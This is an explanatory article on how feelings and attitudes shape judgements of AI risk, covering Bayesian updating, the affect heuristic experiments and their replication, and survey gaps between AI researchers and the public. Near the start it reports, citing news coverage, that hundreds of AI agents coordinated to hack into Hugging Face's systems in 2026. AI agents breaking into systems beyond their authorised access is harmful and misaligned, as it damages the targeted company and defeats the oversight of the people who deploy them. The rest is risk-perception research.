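# How feelings and attitudes shape judgements of AI risk, and how to elicit beliefs free of them

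## Affect, attitudes and beliefs about AI risk

People who like artificial intelligence (AI) tend to rate it safe and useful, and people who dislike it tend to rate it dangerous and useless. Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, trace this pattern to the first studies of risk perception in the 1970s. They note that risky activities tend to be the beneficial ones in the world, but that high risk goes with low benefit in people's ratings. The cause is less clear. Liking a technology might make it seem safe, or seeing it as safe might make people like it. Another factor, such as how far a person trusts companies and governments, might produce both. This uncertainty applies to low estimates of AI risk as much as to high ones.

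In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision) hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that hundreds of agents coordinated to get into the company's systems. Suppose two people, Ruth and Owen, read the same report of this. When asked how probable it is that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, Ruth answers 3% and Owen 43%. Their answers don't show that Ruth likes the technology too much to take the incident seriously, or that fear distorted Owen's judgement.

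### How the same report can lead to 3% and 43%

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same thing as odds of 1:4, one chance for and four against. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an incident like the one at Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening by now if the world is heading for the catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 3. Suppose also that Ruth and Owen both accept this ratio.

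Before reading the report, Ruth put the probability of the catastrophe at 1%, or odds of 1:99. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3:99, and 3/(3 + 99) is just under 3%. Owen started at 20%, or 1:4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3:4, and 3/(3 + 4) is about 43%.

So Owen and Ruth both updated correctly, even though Owen's estimate rose by 23 percentage points and Ruth's by only 2, widening the gap between them from 19 points to 40. Their odds rose by the same factor, so Owen's were about 25 times Ruth's both before and after the report. Ruth would need three more independent incidents of the same weight to reach 45%, roughly where Owen stands after one.

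Disagreement after seeing the same evidence therefore doesn't prove that anyone is biased. But the rule doesn't determine the starting beliefs of 1% and 20%, and feelings may have shaped them. Ruth may have reasoned from a long record of failed predictions of doom, or she may just enjoy the products. Owen may have thought hard about how people could control systems more capable than themselves, or he may have felt dread first and found the arguments later. Feelings can also affect the likelihood ratio. If Ruth had dismissed the report because she likes OpenAI, she would in effect have used a ratio of 1 and stayed at 1%. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and to detect it they need to know what a person believed beforehand.

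### Feelings, ratings and probabilities

Slovic and colleagues define affect as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person experiences as a feeling, consciously or not, and that marks a thing as positive or negative. They give the example of how quickly a reader feels something at the word "treasure" or "hate". Affect is integral when the thing being judged causes it, as when Owen shudders at the thought of agents cooperating in a break-in. It is incidental when something else causes it. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) describe experiments in which researchers cheered people up with small gifts such as a bag of candy. People in a good mood were generally more optimistic about their chances in a lottery, although the gift did not affect those chances.

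An attitude is an overall evaluation of a thing as good or bad. It lasts longer than a feeling and may rest on feelings, beliefs or both. For example, a radiologist can approve of AI on balance without feeling any warmth towards it.

Two further terms, perceived risk and risk belief, refer to different measurements. Perceived risk is a rating of how risky something seems, usually on a scale without units. A risk belief is the probability a person assigns to a defined harmful event happening by a stated date, such as Ruth's 3%. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measures perceived risk using a 2023 survey in which 1,099 US adults rated their agreement with the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The mean was 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4.

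That 3.86 does not correspond to any probability. A respondent who puts extinction at 10% could sensibly tick 2, because 10% is not "likely", while another with the same estimate could tick 6, because 10% is an appalling chance of extinction. The statement also has no date, so one person may have in mind the next decade and another the next thousand years. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2017), in *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations*, review evidence that a word like "likely" stands for different numbers to different people, and even to one person in different contexts. For example, a "likely" snowfall may mean a higher probability in December than in October. They add that researchers cannot compare answers on a 1 to 7 scale with observed frequencies, and so cannot use them to tell whether people over- or underestimate a risk. Nor can anyone update a rating with Bayes' rule, which requires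 a probability or odds, such as 1:99.

Asking for percentages makes answers comparable but does not guarantee that they are free of feeling. In a large US survey of 15- and 16-year-olds, which Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff helped design, the teenagers gave on average an 18% chance of dying within the next year, when the true figure was below 0.1%. Part of the excess came from answers of 50%, which many people use to mean "I don't know". Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, speculates that the teenagers also confused the chance of dying with how terrible it would be. Older adults' estimates of their own survival came reasonably close to the life tables, which is a reason for caution about this explanation. But the same confusion could affect estimates of extinction risk from AI, since extinction is about as terrible as an outcome can be, and there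 is no life table to check them against.

The two measurements can also differ from how the same person feels. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people commonly fear plane crashes, which they recognise as highly unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are more likely. Similarly, Ruth could worry a lot about AI risk and Owen very little, even though her figure is 3% and his is 43%.

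### Ratings and probabilities in public argument

Both kinds of number now appear in politics. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or near-extinction. In September 2026 the term spread beyond AI labs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers called for regulation after the two warnings. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that President Trump called the claim that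 AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". By November, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously.

Some retellings of these estimates blurred details of probability, timing or outcome. In The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*, Coxon warns that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade"; in WLRN's version it is "in a decade", which allows several more years. The title of Care2's petition, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, omits Hubinger's "over" and his ten-year limit. Axios lists Hubinger's figure alongside a 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Amodei's number was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

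Forecasts also come from superforecasters, people whom researchers select for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Policymakers can compare these estimates with those of AI specialists, who know more about the technology but may have chosen their field because of their feelings about AI.

Although these ratings are vague, they also predict support for policies on AI. Bullock and colleagues averaged the extinction item with three others about harm from AI. With trust and demographics held constant, respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were about half a standard deviation more supportive of slowing AI development and 0.59 standard deviations more supportive of banning its most advanced forms.

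People often dismiss an estimate of AI risk by attributing it to a motive. Axios notes that many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. One could as easily attribute a low estimate to a wish to keep building AI. People rarely test these claims about what caused a belief, and even a correct one would not settle whether the estimate is right, since beliefs that began in dread or enthusiasm can turn out to be true.

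### Three accounts of the link

On the attitude-first account, also called top-down, people start from an overall evaluation and derive particular judgements from it. Slovic and colleagues hold that affect precedes and directs judgements of risk and benefit, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic. A related version comes from social judgement theory, which Scholderer (2004) sets out in detail in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*. People compare each new claim with the position they already hold. They accept claims close to it, reject claims far from it, and are indifferent to those in between. They evaluate a new object by the familiar category they place it in, so somebody who dislikes nuclear power and gene technology may group AI with them before learning anything about it. Such a person often finds opposing arguments irrelevant rather than false. For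 example, a committed opponent of AI may be unmoved by the claim that it speeds up drug discovery.

The belief-first account runs bottom-up. Its classic form is the psychologist Martin Fishbein's model of 1963, in which an attitude is a sum over the attributes a person has in mind:

attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + b₃e₃ + …

Each b is the subjective probability that the object has the attribute, and each e is how good or bad the person considers that attribute. Suppose someone gives AI an 80% chance of speeding up medical research (rated +3), a 30% chance of causing mass unemployment (−2) and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (−10). The attitude is 2.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is mildly favourable. If evidence raises the probability of catastrophe to 40%, the sum falls to −2.2, and the person now dislikes AI as a result of the change in their risk belief.

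On the common-cause account, a third factor shapes both attitudes towards AI and beliefs about its risks, rather than one producing the other. General pessimism, for example, could make a person both less favourable towards AI and quicker to expect disaster from it. In *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), respondents who saw worse driving problems in their own communities held slightly less favourable views of AI in general, which may reflect such pessimism. The coefficient was only −0.075, so pessimism of this kind would explain very little by itself. Occupation could also be a common cause, because a job in an AI company brings a salary and a circle of colleagues as well as close contact with the systems.

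Researchers have studied trust more than any other possible common cause, but its causal role is hard to establish. In the data of Bullock and colleagues, perceived risk and trust in AI technologies correlate at −0.43. General distrust could explain both answers, but people may also distrust AI because they think it is dangerous, or say they distrust it because they dislike it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) examined a similar question in *Trust in risk regulation*, using three British datasets on genetically modified food. Their results suggested that trust in regulators was more an expression of people's acceptance of the food than a cause of it. If the same holds for AI, trust is another expression of people's attitude to AI and a poor candidate for the common cause.

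The accounts predict different results when someone changes one factor and holds the others constant. The table lists the predictions of each account in its pure form.

| Account | Change the attitude, with no new evidence about risk | Change the evidence about risk, with no direct appeal to feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude first | The risk belief moves with the attitude | The risk belief barely moves unless the attitude does |
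| Beliefs first | The risk belief stays put | The risk belief moves, and the attitude follows |
| Common cause | The risk belief stays put | The risk belief moves, but the attitude does not follow |

The common-cause account also predicts that a change in the shared cause, such as a collapse of trust in institutions, would shift attitude and risk belief together.

Few people are likely to fit one row exactly. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that feelings and deliberate assessments of risk influence each other. If so, researchers should measure how strong each influence is, and in whom. This is hard to do with a single survey, because models with different causal directions can fit the same correlations equally well. News events are not much more helpful. The Hugging Face hack was both frightening and informative, so if attitudes and risk beliefs both became more negative after it, all three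 accounts could explain the change. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the feeling while keeping the evidence constant, or vice versa.

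## Experiments on how feelings change judgements of risk

Experimenters can change people's feelings without changing their evidence about a risk by using something unrelated to the risk to induce the feelings. In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper story, such as an account of a death, and then estimate how many people die from various causes. A sad story raised the estimates, and a happy one lowered them by a similar amount. The sad story raised estimates whether or not the hazard resembled the one in the story, although Johnson and Tversky had expected an account of a death from leukaemia, for example, to raise estimates for cancers more than for accidents.

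This uniformity suggests that mood was the cause. A reader who took the story as evidence about leukaemia would have had no reason to revise an estimate for floods. Another strength of the experiment is that participants estimated frequencies, which are closer to a risk belief than ratings from 1 to 7 are. But it tested only incidental affect. A bad morning may raise Owen's 43%, but it would also raise his estimate for house fires, and a passing mood cannot explain a lasting difference between him and Ruth.

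*Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* (Masters, Lloyd and Starmer, 2024) tested for the same spillover in choices with real money. Subjects watched a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef, a tense scene from *The Shining* that reliably produces fear and little else, or news reports from Britain's "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s. They then chose between lottery tickets and guaranteed sums of money. One lottery gave a 50% chance of winning £12, and the other had an unknown chance of winning, which economists call ambiguity. Both disturbing clips changed how subjects valued the lotteries, the news reports more than the film. The effect was stronger when the odds were unknown, as they are for a catastrophe that has never happened. However, only men showed the effect, and the fear subjects reported did not predict their valuations.

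Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they may push judgements of risk in opposite directions. Lerner and Keltner compared the two in 2000 and 2001. *The Emotional Corona Pandemic*, a student report on Covid-19 by Khidri, Lindqvist and colleagues, summarises the earlier findings as showing that fear increases perceived risk and anger reduces it. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that angry people feel certain about what happened and able to do something about it, while frightened people feel uncertain and powerless. If that holds for AI, an illustrator who is furious that a company trained a model on her drawings could dislike AI as much as Owen does and still think a catastrophe unlikely. A survey that records only how much people like or dislike AI would miss this difference. The evidence calls for some caution, because the results of Masters and colleagues cast doubt on some of the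 links that earlier researchers had drawn between particular emotions and risk-taking.

### Judging risk and benefit from one feeling

The affect heuristic concerns integral affect, the feeling that the hazard itself evokes. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) provided its first support. They had people judge the risks and benefits of activities such as using pesticides, and rate each activity on scales such as good/bad, nice/awful and dread/not dread. The more people liked an activity, the lower they tended to judge its risks and the higher its benefits. Slovic and colleagues cite this result as evidence for their view that the feeling comes before the judgements.

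In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to rule out an explanation of the same ratings that doesn't involve feelings. Someone rating the risk of X-rays may subtract the benefits and report the net risk. Their rating then falls as the benefits rise, even if they feel nothing about X-rays.

Consulting a feeling takes less effort than weighing risks against benefits, so Finucane and colleagues tested whether people rely on feelings more when hurried. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, on scales from 1 to 7. About half took as long as they liked. The rest saw a clock count down 5.2 seconds, after which the computer beeped until they answered. If the students were using a feeling as a shortcut, time pressure should have strengthened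 the inverse relation between their ratings of risk and benefit.

Time pressure did strengthen the negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings, though how clearly depends on the comparison. Finucane and colleagues first correlated each student's risk and benefit ratings across the hazards, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their extreme ratings would have dominated the correlations. The average correlation was −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it. They report p = 0.05 for this difference on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.11, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

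They also compared students with one another on each hazard. Under time pressure, students who saw more benefit in alcohol tended to see less risk in it, with a correlation of −0.71. Without time pressure, the correlation was 0.07. Averaged over all 23 hazards, the correlations were −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. This comparison between students is more relevant to AI, where the question is why people disagree about a single technology. Its results also fit better with the later statement by Slovic and colleagues that the inverse relation "increased greatly" under time pressure.

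Even so, putting people under time pressure cannot show what the shortcut is. A rushed student might rely on a feeling about nuclear power or on an opinion formed over years of reading.

In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) gave 41 Swedish students a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an answer that comes quickly to mind. One question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Students who did better on the test had weaker inverse correlations between their judgements of risk and benefit. After Skagerlund and colleagues controlled for general intelligence, this link shrank from 0.44 to 0.32 and only just reached significance (p = 0.043). This is weak evidence, because the study had so few students and used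 eight different measures of ability.

Their larger study tested another possible explanation, that people create the inverse relation by rating risk and benefit side by side. Of 575 Swedish adults, some rated 64 activities for risk only, some for benefit only, and some for both. The correlation between the average ratings was −0.86 when different people supplied the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people did, so the inverse relation does not depend on answering both questions together.

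But a correlation that strong need not be a mistake. The activities ranged from taking ecstasy and shoplifting to reading and drinking water, and the riskier ones probably are less beneficial. Finucane and colleagues argue that dangerous, useless activities are rare because societies forbid them, but the Swedish questionnaire included several forbidden activities. It is therefore unclear whether the more reflective students, whose correlations were weaker, judged more accurately.

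### Information about benefit, and its effect on perceived risk

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues used information to try to change people's feelings about a technology. They had 219 students at the University of Oregon rate the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rate them again. All three paragraphs a student read made the same kind of point, which was either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. Students given the high-benefit paragraph on nuclear power read that it does not depend on dwindling fossil fuels or imported oil and could meet growing demand for electricity. The paragraph did not mention accidents or waste.

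If people use the affect heuristic, this paragraph should make them like nuclear power more and therefore judge it safer. If they judge risk and benefit separately, their risk ratings should not change. Two decades later, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same paragraphs and a much larger sample. The table compares the original predictions with the average changes in the replication.

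| What the paragraph described | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change in the replication (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Perceived risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Perceived risk rises | −0.14 |
| High risk | Perceived benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Perceived benefit rises | +0.74 |

The original experiment gave similar results. After students read a paragraph saying that nuclear power has a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph had not described any benefits. Individual answers fit this pattern much less consistently. The paragraphs changed the rating they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the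 time, and otherwise stayed the same.

Efendić and colleagues preregistered their study and, after exclusions, analysed the answers of 776 people in the United States and 776 in the United Kingdom. Like the original team, they correlated the change in the rating that a paragraph addressed with the change in the other rating. They used twelve data points, one for each pairing of a technology with a type of paragraph. The correlation was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. They report the original figure as −0.74.

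These correlations reflect how consistently the two ratings moved in opposite directions, so even a tiny effect could produce a correlation of −0.87 if it appeared in every condition. The average changes, which were at most about one point in ten, better show how far information about one attribute shifts judgements of the other.

One of the four predictions failed. People who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their benefit ratings considerably, but they did not judge the technology any riskier. The original data had already contained such exceptions, for nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of a low benefit may be too dull to change anyone's feelings. In the natural gas paragraph, for example, people read that gas cannot run a refrigerator motor. Efendić and colleagues also suggest that people may know that a technology with little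 benefit is unlikely to survive if it is also dangerous.

The affect heuristic is compatible with dull paragraphs, but it is harder to reconcile with the other explanation, that people reason about risk from what they know. Asking people how they felt about each technology after reading could have helped to decide between the two, but neither team did this.

Efendić and colleagues asked the American participants about their general mood. The inverse relation was somewhat stronger among those in a more pleasant mood, whereas in an earlier experiment by Västfjäll and others (2014), a negative mood strengthened it. Few of the Americans were in a negative mood, so the replication does little to resolve the conflict between these results.

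### Explanations that do not involve feelings

The replication is strong evidence that telling people about a technology's benefits can lower their estimate of its risk. However, Efendić and colleagues say that neither their design nor the original provides direct evidence that this effect works through feelings. In *Risk as affect*, Van Schaik, Renaud and colleagues similarly criticise the wider research on the affect heuristic for not measuring affect itself. They set out to test the heuristic on cybersecurity risks.

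Alternatively, people may infer a technology's benefit from its risk, or its risk from its benefit. Finucane and colleagues wrote their paragraphs so that information about risk would have no logical bearing on benefit, but readers may have seen a connection. A reader who learns that federal inspectors work at every nuclear plant might conclude that the plants run reliably and so supply more power. A reader who learns that a country gets much of its electricity from nuclear power might think that it would not rely on anything very dangerous. These inferences could be wrong, but the reader is treating the paragraph as evidence about the other attribute, which in Bayes' rule means giving it a likelihood ratio other than 1.

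Another possibility is that people take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The two questions would then be nearly the same, and a paragraph that improved someone's opinion of natural gas would change both answers without changing their beliefs about explosions or leaks. Efendić and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking for the probability of a defined event, because it is harder to express general disapproval with an answer like "a 3% chance by 2050".

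In an exploratory analysis, Efendić and colleagues also found that the change in the rating the paragraph addressed statistically accounted for part of the change in the other rating. This would be expected if people infer benefit from risk, but also under the affect heuristic, because two ratings that follow the same feeling will move together.

The difference matters when interpreting a changed estimate. Suppose Ruth reads that AI has helped to find a new antibiotic, and lowers her probability of catastrophe from 3% to 2%. She might simply have come to like the technology more. Or she might have reasoned that if AI systems reliably do what medical researchers ask, that is some evidence that people can control them. In the second case, she has an argument that Owen can examine and dispute.

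### Recalled examples as a rival to feelings

People may also judge a risk by how many examples of it they can remember, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, compared this with the affect heuristic in two studies of students. They asked, for instance, which of two causes of death kills more people, and tested whether the answers were better predicted by the number of victims a student could recall among family, friends and acquaintances or by the dread each cause evoked. Overall, the number of victims recalled predicted the answers best. Dread mattered relatively more when students judged which cause carried the higher risk, or how much public money should go towards saving one person from a given cause.

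The influence of feelings therefore depends partly on the question. Pachur and colleagues cite a 1979 study in which people estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of any hazard on the list, but rated it the riskiest. These answers are consistent because a rating of risk can include the potential for disaster as well as the usual death toll. Most experiments on the affect heuristic use such ratings, so they may overstate how much feelings would change a probability estimate, although Johnson and Tversky found that feelings affect numerical estimates too.

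Pachur and colleagues only measured what people remembered and felt, whereas Efendić (2021) changed both in *How do People Judge Risk?*. He asked 143 Americans about 11 causes of death, including stomach cancer, homicide and car accidents. For each cause, he asked them to think of either two or eight people they knew of who had died from it, and showed them either a distressing picture or no picture, both chosen at random. They then estimated how many Americans die from that cause each year. The median estimate was 25,000 when he asked for two examples and 30,000 when he asked for eight. The pictures did not significantly change the estimates.

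The comparison that seemed to favour memory over feeling was uneven, because the pictures barely changed how people felt. Their average rating fell only from about 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). Most people evidently felt bad about stomach cancer already. The memory task was also weak, since people could not recall a single victim in 62.5% of trials. Efendić also found signs that recalling deaths made people feel worse, which in turn raised their estimates, but he warns that this result was close to the margin of error.

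Memories of deaths among people we know are often a good guide to risk, and Pachur and colleagues found that they tracked real death rates clearly better than feelings did. Nobody can recall a past human extinction, so people judging that risk have to rely on arguments, news, films or feelings. Pachur and colleagues found indications that people turn to their feelings when memory doesn't help. But when Efendić looked only at the trials in which people had recalled nobody, the pictures still had no significant effect.

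### Whether "affect" means emotion or attitude

Sjöberg (2006), in *Will the Real Meaning of Affect Please Stand Up?*, objected to how researchers use the word "affect". He argued that it means emotion in ordinary language and in most of psychology, and that there is only weak evidence that emotion drives perceived risk. The correlations others had cited as evidence were around 0.3, which leaves about 90% of the differences in perceived risk unexplained. He found that the perceived severity of the consequences mattered far more. A person can recognise that a reactor accident would be terrible without feeling frightened, so he considered it wrong, and possibly harmful to policy, to portray the public as emotional and irrational.

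The scales that Alhakami and Slovic used show why the wording matters. Marking pesticides as "bad" rather than "good" records an evaluation, and psychologists commonly use such scales to measure attitudes. If people call pesticides bad because they have concluded that pesticides cause cancer, the supposed measure of feeling is a result of the risk belief. A correlation between the good/bad scale and perceived risk can't show whether the feeling or the risk belief came first.

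A year before Sjöberg's article, Slovic and colleagues had distinguished affect, which they called a "faint whisper of emotion", from strong emotions such as fear. They defined affect as the sense that something is good or bad. On that definition, a good/bad scale is a reasonable measure, and a person can use the affect heuristic while calm. This answers Sjöberg's point about the meaning of "affect", but the problem of causal direction remains, since a faint sense that something is bad can also come from a belief about it.

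An experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein, described by Slovic and colleagues, gives better evidence that feelings can affect choices separately from beliefs. People could win $1 by drawing a red jelly bean from either a bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a bowl with 7 in 100. Many chose the bowl with seven, and said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance. The feeling changed their choice but not their belief about the odds, so anyone who inferred their beliefs from their choices would have been wrong.

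### Applying the results to AI

These experiments dealt with nuclear power, natural gas, food preservatives, everyday activities, causes of death and lotteries, so it is unclear how far their results apply to AI. Surveys find a negative correlation between the risks and benefits that people see in AI, but we would also expect one if people's beliefs about AI shaped their feelings, rather than the other way round.

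Finucane and colleagues' second experiment would need changes before it could be used for AI. The researchers could treat any change in the risk rating as a sign of feeling only because a paragraph about oil imports has little to do with reactor accidents. With AI, the same ability often produces both the benefit and the danger. A paragraph explaining that a model can do the work of a skilled biologist describes a benefit to medicine, but it is also evidence that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Readers who left their estimate of the danger unchanged would be ignoring this evidence. A researcher would need to ask readers what they thought the paragraph implied about the danger, and how it made them feel, before concluding that affect had changed their estimates.

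## How the public and AI researchers rate the risks and benefits of AI

People who see more risk in AI tend to see less benefit in it, but this pattern is much stronger among the public than among AI researchers. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI*, compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI researchers. *AI & Society* later published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

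Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true, which Brauner and colleagues call "value". They converted the answers from six-point scales to a range from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

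On average, the researchers rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Both groups rated their value negatively on average (−4 among researchers and −20 among the public). The gaps between the groups are at most about half a step on the original scale. The table gives the averages for six of the scenarios, with the researchers' figure first.

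| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 79 / 47 | 5 / 21 | 61 / 16 |
| independently drives automobiles | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 50 / 4 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 3 / −34 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −59 / −33 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |

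The researchers were, however, more worried than the public about AI favouring certain groups and about AI supervising people's behaviour in public. The two groups gave job losses almost the same risk rating, but their value ratings differed by 36 points, so better information about the risk would probably not resolve their disagreement.

The ratings for "destroys humanity" show that perceived risk can differ greatly from a risk belief. Researchers rated this scenario as much less risky for them personally than AI knowing everything about them (31 versus 74), presumably because they thought extinction very unlikely. Their risk ratings would then mix how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. Probability estimates have to come from forecasting tournaments and surveys that ask researchers directly about catastrophe.

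The public's value rating for the same scenario is also oddly mild. A score of −43 corresponds to about 2.4 on the original scale, where 1 was the most negative answer, and few people can think the end of humanity is only moderately bad. Some may have answered carelessly, and others may have chosen a milder answer to show that they didn't take the scenario seriously.

Answers like these pull the public's averages towards the middle. Brauner and colleagues suggest that the researchers' averages are more spread out because researchers have more nuanced views, but careless answers from the public could produce the same contrast. Chance could also produce it, because only about 25 researchers rated each scenario, compared with more than 230 members of the public.

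The sample of researchers was also unusual. Brauner and colleagues emailed about 450 researchers and asked them to forward the invitation, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents worked in Germany, and 78% were men. Just over half described their knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Older members of the public saw more risk and less benefit in AI, so age may explain part of the gap between the groups.

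Other experts have given gloomier answers. The research centre Imagining the Digital Future asked technology experts and the US public where AI would do more harm than good. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about privacy (79% of experts against 66% of the public) and much more so about wealth inequality (70% against 37%), but less pessimistic about employment (43% against 55%). Whether experts seem more worried than the public therefore depends on which experts researchers ask and what they ask about.

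### Correlations between people and between scenarios

Brauner and colleagues calculated the correlations among the ratings in their study in two ways. They averaged each person's ratings across scenarios to see whether people who see more risk in AI also see less benefit in it. They also averaged each scenario's ratings across people to see whether uses of AI that look riskier also look less beneficial.

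The two correlations can even have opposite signs. Suppose Ruth and Owen rate two uses of AI from 1 to 6. Ruth gives medical diagnosis 2 for risk and 5 for benefit, and surveillance 5 for risk and 2 for benefit. Owen expects AI to be more powerful than Ruth does, so each of his ratings is one point higher than hers. The correlation across scenarios is negative because both of them consider surveillance riskier and less beneficial than diagnosis. The correlation across people is positive because Owen's average ratings for risk and benefit (4.5 each) are both higher than Ruth's (3.5 each).

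| Correlation | Between people: researchers | Between people: public | Between scenarios: researchers | Between scenarios: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Risk and value | −0.42 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| Benefit and value | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood and risk | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
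| Likelihood and value | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Across scenarios, the correlation between rated risk and rated benefit is almost the same for the public and AI researchers. As with the everyday activities that Swedish adults rated, the riskier uses of AI may simply be less useful.

When we compare people, differences in perceived benefit account for about 41% of the variation in perceived risk among the public (the correlation of 0.64, squared), but only 9% among researchers. Differences between scenarios, such as diagnosis and surveillance, cannot explain the public's correlation, because everyone rated scenarios from the same list.

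One explanation is that the public knows less about AI and so relies more on a general feeling about it. But a belief could have the same effect, because someone who thinks AI systems make a lot of mistakes has good reason to rate them as both riskier and less useful. Brauner and colleagues say their short scenarios probably captured affective reactions more than careful thought, but they did not measure feelings separately.

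They also used a regression to estimate how much risk and benefit each contribute to value:

value = constant + (risk weight × risk) + (benefit weight × benefit)

Each weight describes how value changes with one rating while the other stays fixed. Among the public, the weights were −0.36 for risk and 0.70 for benefit, so benefit counted for about twice as much as risk, and the two ratings together explained 82% of the variation in value. Among researchers, the weights were −0.20 and 0.62, so benefit counted for about three times as much, and the ratings explained 55%. Chance could easily explain the difference in benefit weights between the groups, but it is unlikely to explain the difference in risk weights, which is about 2.5 times its standard error.

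Brauner and colleagues conclude that researchers give risk less weight than the public does, but their regression between scenarios found nearly equal risk weights, −0.48 for researchers and −0.50 for the public. Both groups therefore mark down a riskier use of AI by about the same amount. Researchers differ in that those who see a lot of risk in AI as a whole often still think well of it. This could be because people who think the risks make AI a bad thing have a reason not to become AI researchers.

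Neither the correlations nor the regression can show which rating shapes the others. The same is true of path models, which chain several such regressions together.

### Why researchers tend to expect what they value

Researchers who thought the developments more likely also tended to rate them more positively (correlation 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.54), but among the public the correlation was only 0.04. Brauner and colleagues pay less attention to this difference between the groups. Members of the public who thought the developments more likely saw slightly more benefit but also slightly more risk, and the two roughly cancelled out in their value ratings.

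Wishful thinking does not explain the researchers' pattern well. Researchers who want AI to succeed might come to believe that it soon will, but wishful thinking should also make them doubt the developments they dislike, and as a group they did not do this consistently. They rated misuse by criminals as both the most likely and the worst of all 71 scenarios. Across scenarios, likelihood and value correlated at only 0.27.

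Knowledge could also explain the pattern. Researchers who have seen AI systems perform well have reason to expect more developments, and to think them more useful, than researchers who have mostly seen systems fail. The correlation of 0.40 between likelihood and benefit fits this explanation.

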